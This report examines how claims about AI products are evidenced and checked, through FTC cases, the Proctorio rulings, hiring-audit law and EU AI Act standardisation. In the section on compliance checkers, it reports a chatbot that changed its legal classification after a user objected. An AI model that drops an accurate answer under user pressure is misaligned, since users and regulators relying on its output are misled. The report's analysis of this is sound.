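Suppose the vendor of the essay marker advertises that its confidence threshold "catches doubtful marks". The vendor can make this design claim without testing anything. If it runs the software on its own essays and counts the errors, it has an internal test. University researchers might publish their own trial, or an auditor might examine the product under a contract or a legal duty.

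| Evidence | Who chose the test | Who saw the data | Who can be held liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design claim | Possibly nobody, since there may be no test | Possibly nobody | The supplier, for misleading advertising |
| Internal test | The supplier | The supplier, and any authority that asks | The provider, if the AI Act requires the test |
| Published test | The researchers | Readers see the method and results, and sometimes the data | The researchers answer for their study, not for the product |
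| Audit | The auditor, within limits set by the client or the law | The auditor and often the client, but not always the public | The auditor, to its client; duties to anyone else depend on national law, as with the PIP implants |

A buyer learns less from an audit than from a small published trial with a clear method if the audit's client sets narrow questions and keeps the report private. Internal tests can also be somewhat credible when the provider risks a fine for false answers. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, authorities can fine a large provider up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for answering their requests with incorrect or misleading information.

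### Weapons scanners in American schools

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners called Evolv Express. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reported that about 800 schools in 40 states used them. According to *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), the company allegedly claimed that its "AI-powered" system could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and do both better than a metal detector. It also promised to cut staffing costs by 70%.

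The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged these claims in November 2024, and all five commissioners voted for the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first count as covering both false and unsubstantiated claims. A supplier can therefore break the law by advertising a performance figure without adequate evidence, even if nobody has proved the figure wrong.

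ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* describes a school scanner that missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used in a stabbing there. The FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, alleges that the scanners detect only metal, so the distinction from a metal detector was a matter of marketing.

An outside laboratory had tested the scanners years earlier, but customers did not see all the results. In 2022, BBC News reported on a private version of the test report, which the research firm IPVM had obtained through a freedom of information request. Testers had walked through the scanner with large knives 24 times, and it had failed to detect the knives 42% of the time. The public version of the report omitted this result. According to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*, the BBC later found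 that Evolv's claims of UK government testing and approval were untrue.

Evolv settled without a fine. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), filed in federal court on 5 December, bars the company from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, staffing costs, AI and the results of any testing. It also gave some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 the right to cancel them.

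Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the order does not establish how many weapons the scanners miss. Schools' experience does not establish this either. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reported that some Utah schools had problems with the scanners, while others valued them as a deterrent. A scanner may well deter some pupils from bringing a knife, but a school that has never found a knife cannot tell whether the scanner works or nobody has tried to bring one in.

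### An AI detector tested on the wrong kind of text

The company Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC (2025), Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content found it to be 53% accurate.

The two figures could both be correct. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing, while the company sold it for everything from blog posts to encyclopaedia entries. A detector could score 98% on academic text and still do little better than chance on blog posts. The company's mistake would then be applying the 98% figure to other kinds of writing.

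A teacher who relied on the higher figure could accuse many innocent pupils. Suppose 30 pupils submit personal essays, 3 of them used AI, and the detector is equally accurate on human and AI writing, although one cannot tell this from a single accuracy figure.

| | At 98% accuracy | At 53% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged, out of 3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Honest essays flagged, out of 27 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

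At 53%, nearly nine out of ten accusations would be wrong.

The FTC gave final approval to an order that stops Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence. CyberScoop reported that the company also had to retract its claims and notify its customers. Workado must have its evidence before it advertises, much as the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have test results before they sell. But the FTC acted after customers had used the detector, and the order does not help any pupil who lost marks because of the detector.

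### Two rulings on exam proctoring in Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam during the pandemic. To take her exams at home in 2020–21, she had to pass a webcam check by Proctorio, a program that uses face detection to confirm that somebody is present. It repeatedly displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and she sometimes had to log in again during an exam. Pocornie, who is black, suspected that the software worked less well on dark skin. The university and Proctorio denied this.

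Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. The dispute was about indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. She had no effective way to examine the software, but the Court of Justice of the EU had held that people in this position can rely on more general data, which made her case possible.

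The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains how the burden of proof moved:

1. Pocornie had to present facts that made discrimination plausible. The university agreed that the software had inconvenienced her on several occasions.
2. She could point to academic research showing that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. Together, these facts created a presumption of discrimination.
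3. The university then had to show that the software had not discriminated. It cited a study that Proctorio had commissioned from an outside party, but the study was not public and the institute could not examine it.
4. The university also offered its login records, which did not compare Pocornie sufficiently with other students. The institute gave it ten weeks to produce better evidence.

This interim ruling of December 2022 was the first time anyone had persuaded the institute to presume that an algorithm had discriminated. The supplier's study did not prevent the ruling, because the study was private and its results were hard to believe when nobody could read how the product had been tested.

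The university won on the main point in October 2023. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) quotes the institute's finding that Pocornie had no more problems than other students. The institute attributed her longer check and her restart to causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses.

Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* reports that, according to the university's investigation, Pocornie sat 15 exams and got through the webcam check within a minute in all but one, when she was delayed for two minutes. Her chat log with a support agent that day showed that her glasses were the problem. Detailed records of her own exams therefore mattered more than general research about face detection or the supplier's assurance that an audit had found no significant bias.

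However, these records contain only what the designers chose to measure, which may not include a student's workaround. Pocornie said she had to sit her exams with a lamp shining in her face, while her white fellow students did not. If she had switched on the lamp before the check, a log of login times would show a normal result but not that she needed a lamp to get it.

*Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reported two objections to the evidence: one of VU Amsterdam's own professors had written the statistical report, and the institute had judged Pocornie's case in isolation. The second objection is more serious, because records that clear the software in one student's case do not show that it works equally well for dark-skinned students as a group. The institute accepted this and said that Proctorio or similar software might still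 discriminate in other situations.

A statistical audit of the whole group would not have settled the legal question by itself either. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report commissioned by the institute, that fairness metrics overlap with the legal test but can never replace it. A practice that affects groups differently can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve that aim. That judgement depends on context, including whether people can get a wrong decision corrected in time.

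The university did lose on how it handled Pocornie's complaint. According to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*, the university waited seven months before dealing with the complaint, a delay the institute attributed to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and its use of remote exams.

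That delay would matter under the AI Act, which requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A university that kept them only that long and took seven months to open a complaint could have deleted the kind of logs that cleared VU Amsterdam. Deletion would also hurt the student if the logs supported her.

The institute did not blame VU Amsterdam for failing to test the software in advance, accepting that the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic. *From data subjects to data suspects*, an article on proctoring cases written before the final ruling, took the stricter view that universities must make sure, before using such software, that it will not unduly disadvantage any students, and should choose their suppliers accordingly. The institute later moved in this direction, advising schools to assess such systems thoroughly before using them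 and to make demands of suppliers on equal treatment (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

The case was against the university, not Proctorio, so a deployer can end up defending a supplier's claim without having seen the evidence behind it. Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* notes that the institute's decisions are not binding and carry no fines or damages.

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at another Dutch university, the University of Twente, tested a different claim about the same product, that it helps catch cheats. They asked 30 Twente students to sit a test, telling six to cheat and five others to act nervously but answer honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats, and a person who checked independently caught one.

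Six cheats are too few to give a precise detection rate. Software that caught 39% of cheats would miss six in a row about one time in 20. The students also studied computer science, so they may have cheated more skilfully than most. But anyone can read how the researchers set up the test and repeat it with more students, which was impossible with the study that Proctorio commissioned.

### CE-marked radiology software

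Buyers of medical software may find little public evidence beyond a CE mark. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues searched for published research on 100 AI products on the European market that helped doctors interpret scans. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them.

The other 36 products had 237 papers between them, about two-thirds of which measured diagnostic accuracy. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence of an actual or potential effect on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. The products' vendors had helped fund or write roughly half of the papers.

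All 100 products were lawfully on sale, and their makers had to hold technical files that might have contained good tests, so these figures do not mean that 64 products failed. Some were in higher risk classes, for which a notified body had to be involved. But a hospital comparing two products still had no independent way to find out which missed fewer tumours.

The share of products with peer-reviewed evidence has since risen, reaching 66% of 173 products in a 2025 follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues. Part of the rise is probably because hospitals, doctors and medical journals expect published trials even where the law does not require them. Such expectations are much weaker in exam marking, so schools may go longer with nothing to check on an essay marker except its CE mark.

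Many published papers are not independent of the vendor, though. The share with neither funding nor authors from the vendor was 45%, slightly lower than before, but the change could be due to chance.

### New York's audits of hiring software

A supplier's own declaration is not enough under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

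The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not require the auditor to test for bias by disability or age, or to check whether the tool picks good employees.

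For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not establish that more than 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might believe that its recruiters have enough say that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which is true.

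The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act leave less room for this, because human involvement alone does not exempt a system. But outsiders still cannot tell whether the provider of an unregistered product classified it correctly.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later audit by the New York State Comptroller, suggested that at least some employers were breaking the law. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance.

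The department relied mainly on complaints, and over about two years it received only two. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain, and the same is true of pupils given a wrong mark. The city's law requires a stricter form of checking than the AI Act does for exam marking, but an employer that never orders an audit runs little risk unless an authority looks for missing audits.

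### Tools that check compliance with the AI Act

A small vendor might try using a free online compliance checker instead of hiring an auditor or a lawyer. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of these tools, chosen from 45 they found in September 2025. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as documentation or a model's test scores.

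The researchers recorded which articles of the Act each tool covered. Coverage was widest for requirements that could be checked with a simple question about the product, and narrower for those that needed evidence to check properly.

| Subject | Articles | Tools covering each article, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and high-risk classification | 5, 6 | 10 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, instructions and human oversight | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 |
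| Logging, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 12, 15 | 4 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment and registration | 27, 49 | 3 |

Six of the questionnaires, including the European Commission's own, choose each question according to the previous answer. None of the six covered Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of what the essay marker's vendor has to prove. Many of the tools aim only to identify a product's risk class, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, so omitting these articles is not necessarily a defect, but it becomes a problem if the vendor mistakes the result for a finding that its product complies.

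None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. If the vendor answers that its product has effective human oversight, the questionnaire would not reveal that examiners get 24 seconds per essay. Some tools also give a compliance score, which can be based on the user's answers without any test of the product.

Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires to see what users receive, and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is appropriate when a tool lacks facts, but the reports often left out which missing fact would settle the question. Sentences with words like "must" and "should" usually repeated a legal duty instead of describing a step the user could take. None of the six cases involved education, though one was a tool for screening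 job applications, which is also high-risk.

The chatbots could discuss more of the Act, but their answers were less consistent. One wrongly classed a system as banned when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was right, but a vendor could object in the same way to get a wrong answer that suited it better.

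Unlike the questionnaires, the two technical tools examined documents or test scores against several of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but they did not cover classification. The vendor of the essay marker could use a questionnaire to learn that its product is high-risk and a technical tool to look for gaps in its documentation. The vendor would still have to find out for itself how often the product gives pupils the wrong mark.

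## What harmonised standards can and cannot prove

A provider that wants to prove its essay marker complies needs an agreed way to test it and an agreed score to reach. Under most EU product laws, manufacturers look for these in harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. As of late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard under the AI Act. That standard covers how a provider organises its work, so following it does not prove that a filter or an approval step works.

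### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has generally limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. In February 2026, the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. It sent its first request on AI in 2023 and an amended version in 2025.
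2. Experts from the national standards bodies write the drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not write the text.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, and their national members then normally vote on it.
4. The Commission reviews the final text against the Act and its own request.
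5. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity begins only at the last step. A vendor can follow a standard before then, and the work may be useful evidence, but no authority has to presume conformity from it.

The presumption of conformity also covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex (Annex ZA in the AI standards) that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague one weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

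The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence, but the vendor still has a duty to comply. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard can point to a test method the Commission has already reviewed instead of defending its own in detail, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong.

An authority can show either that the vendor did not follow the standard, in which case there was never a presumption of conformity, or that the product breaks the law even though the vendor followed it. Article 79 of the Act lets a market surveillance authority evaluate a system that it has reason to think presents a risk, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. For example, if pupils in the bilingual region complained, the authority could have examiners re-mark a sample of minority-language essays and use the error rate as evidence against the vendor.

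When the standard itself is at fault, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The first cited standard

EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, when Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert).

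EN 18286 applies to every sector and covers how a provider sets up, runs and maintains its quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promises companies a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17. It also claims that the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration. The standard helps the essay marker's vendor check its own procedures under internal control, but it doesn't help the vendor examine the product.

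A vendor should not expect EN 18286, the quality management standard, to provide a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas in which the Commission has requested standards. EN 18286 does address risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's announcement. A quality management system needs procedures on these subjects, but having a procedure for testing a filter does not show that the filter passes the test.

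Suppose the vendor's procedure requires an engineer to test every new filter and a manager to sign the report. The staff follow it exactly, but the test includes too few minority-language essays to show that the filter rejects many honest ones. An auditor checking whether the company follows its procedures could find nothing wrong. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will eventually find the fault, and they make it clearer who has to fix it, but they do not show how often the filter fails.

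EN 18286 is also an unusual harmonised standard. Under the checklist that the Commission uses to review standards, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company and its competence. But Article 17 itself regulates the company, so a standard for it can hardly avoid doing the same.

### The standards still in draft

The other standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research reported on 21 October 2026 that every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The table combines draft texts and catalogue entries with *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, published in July.

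| Subject | European draft | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication expected 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | None with this title on the July list | No date |
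| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication expected 12 January 2027 |

An essay-marking system processes text, so the computer vision draft does not apply to it. The most relevant accuracy project is the international ISO/IEC 23282, which covers evaluating systems that process language. It was also unfinished in July.

The two publication dates come from CEN's catalogue entries for *AI trustworthiness framework* (the logging draft) and *prEN 18282*. They may slip, since the logging draft was originally due on 12 February 2025. The Commission also needs time to review a finished standard, and it cited EN 18286 about four months after that standard was approved. At that pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would gain legal effect around the end of September, two months before providers' duties for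 education systems begin.

A delay to one standard can also delay others. The logging draft incorporates parts of three other standards, including those on risk management and quality management, so a vendor would need all four documents to apply it.

CEN and CENELEC took special measures in October 2025 to speed up work on the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that these included giving drafts to small groups of already active experts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. The standards bodies describe this as exceptional and temporary, but it means the first version of a standard could gain legal effect with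 known objections unanswered.

### What a provider can do without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary. If none exists for a requirement, the vendor can choose its own method and justify it in the technical documentation. It can borrow from draft standards, but has to be ready for the final versions to differ.

Under Article 41, the Commission can also write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. Following common specifications creates the same presumption as following a cited standard. Unlike with a standard, however, a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

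The missed deadlines appear to give the Commission grounds to adopt common specifications, but in February 2026 it said it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help a small vendor decide what to test, but would not create a presumption of conformity.

Many companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission considered whether this standard could support Article 17 and rejected it, finding fundamental differences in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. One difference may be that the draft European standard on risk management excludes risks faced by organisations. If the essay marker treats minority-language pupils unfairly, the vendor could lose a contract and the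 pupils could lose school places, and a company can manage the risk to its contract well without doing enough to protect the pupils.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that a vendor is well organised, and the vendor could reuse much of the paperwork for conformity assessment. But a head teacher should not accept the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

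Sceptics worry that a standard can turn a judgement about people's rights into a technical exercise. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, gives them some support. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels, so the committee has left the most contested judgement to providers.

The draft contains an annex on fundamental rights, with a section on deciding when interference with them is acceptable. But the annex is informative, which in a standard means it offers guidance, not requirements. A vendor could depart from it and still follow the standard.

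In other respects, the draft would protect pupils better than a bare checklist. It counts interference with a right as harm even if the person never finds out, so a wrong mark can matter even if the pupil is unaware of it. Its clause on the "hierarchy of risk control" also supports the view that a vendor should try to remove a fault through design before adding a filter.

The committee has a good reason for not choosing a number, since no single error rate would make sense for exam marking, recruitment and power grids, which the same standard has to cover. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods and evidence, supplemented by profiles that set limits for each sector, including education. Luxembourg's July list of the main projects does not include a profile for education.

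Until a standard sets the pass marks, a vendor could follow standards for quality management, risk management and logging, and produce a complete file while choosing every pass mark itself. This is the strongest version of the complaint that conformity assessment can become mere paperwork.

Choosing a measure is difficult even before anyone sets a limit. Suppose a marker gets some minority-language students' marks wrong, giving half of them three points too many and the other half three points too few. The group's average mark would be correct, so a test that compared averages would find no bias, while a test that counted wrong marks would find the problem. The bias draft is meant to set out concepts, measures and requirements, but it would have to specify one of these tests, or require both, to stop a vendor from choosing the more flattering result. The human oversight standard involves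 a similar choice between checking that an override button exists and measuring how many errors teachers catch.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominated JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, and that outsiders could not see whom its members worked for or read its meeting minutes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

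The Commission replied that the committee needs people with technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is a fair answer to the claim that companies outnumber everyone else, but it does not show who has the most influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a charity may have one person covering several committees. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figure, because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform and the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations.

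Groups that represent the public do take part. The committee's experts include people from 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. An association for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and expects it to strengthen protection against unsafe and unfair AI. The EU helps fund this participation. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation, and cover all their standards work, not just AI.

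The Commission refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules, arguing that they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and much of the expertise with them. That is a reasonable objection to banning company employees, but a weaker one to publishing participants' employers. As for publication, the Commission said that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law.

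In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important issues remained, given the legal status of harmonised standards and their possible effect on fundamental rights. She asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The finding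 concerns how the Commission supervises the process, so it does not establish that any particular standard protects pupils well.

Another complaint concerns access to the finished text. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. A vendor can easily afford that, but a parent who wants to know what the vendor promised may not want to pay it. In 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, so the parent can at least request access.

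*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standards to replace the one from 2012.

### Whether two laboratories would get the same result

The Commission's checklist expects tests in a harmonised standard to be reproducible. Two laboratories that heat the same kind of plug until it melts should get nearly the same result. This is harder for AI, because a model's answers vary from run to run. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, testers can reduce the variation by fixing the model's random choices, the hardware and the software versions, but schools will use the product under less controlled conditions.

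One proposal is to define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property. Two laboratories should find a similar share of wrong marks, even if they don't get the same mark for every essay. They would first measure this share under fixed conditions, then vary the inputs and settings in a controlled way and report how much it changes. The provider could supply a ready-made test environment so that others can repeat the tests.

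This seems workable, but the standard would also have to specify the sample. Suppose a marker's true error rate is 8%, the limit is 10%, and each laboratory tests the marker on its own random selection of essays.

| Essays in each test | Chance that a laboratory wrongly fails the marker | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 29% |
| 500 | 5% | 9% |

Laboratories testing the same AI essay marker can disagree even if it always gives the same essay the same mark, because they test it on different essays. Sharing one public set of essays could make them agree more often, but a vendor could then train its model on that set and score better on it than on pupils' essays. A good standard would probably fix the method and sample size while keeping the test essays secret.

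A test can be reproducible without being relevant. Unless the standard required separate results for each language, laboratories could all report the same low overall error rate and miss the harm to minority-language pupils.

### Whether a standard could approve an architecture

A standards committee could, in principle, describe a safe architecture for essay marking in a standard, and the Commission could cite that standard. A system that implemented the architecture correctly would then be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covered. The Commission's checklist even favours requirements on product design.

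The draft logging standard requires an AI system to have the technical capability to record events automatically, but it also requires the provider to identify hazardous situations and decide how much detail the logs need for each. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost school place might count as irreversible harm, so a provider could have to plan to keep logs well beyond the Act's six-month minimum. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a teacher's confirmation that never arrives, as an event.

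Judging by the checklist and by Bisconti and Galisai's proposals, a standard for a safe essay-marking architecture would need to contain at least:

- a design precise enough for two engineers to agree on whether a product has it, including a checkpoint on every route to the gradebook;
- the exams, languages and pupils for which the design is suitable;
- tests of the finished product, with fixed methods and sample sizes;
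- limits for education, such as a maximum rate of wrong marks in each language and a minimum share of errors that examiners must catch;
- the changes after which the vendor must test again;
- an Annex ZA that links each clause to the provision it supports.

Only the first item is architecture. The vendor would still have to show that its product matched the design and passed the tests, so it would be carrying out a conformity assessment, although a much easier one.

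A detailed design could also become outdated while the committee was revising it, particularly if pupils found a way around its filters. The cybersecurity draft is more flexible. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it provides objective criteria for judging technical solutions to threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Vendors are therefore free to adopt better defences, but they have to justify their choices.

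The deemed-compliance rule in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already allows a product to be treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, based on proof rather than a particular design. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that law requires, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that the AI Act demands.

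The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness, which remain under the AI Act. Its standards are also new. The first one supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. An essay marker that schools use only through a website may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and its vendor would then have to prove its cybersecurity directly under the AI Act.
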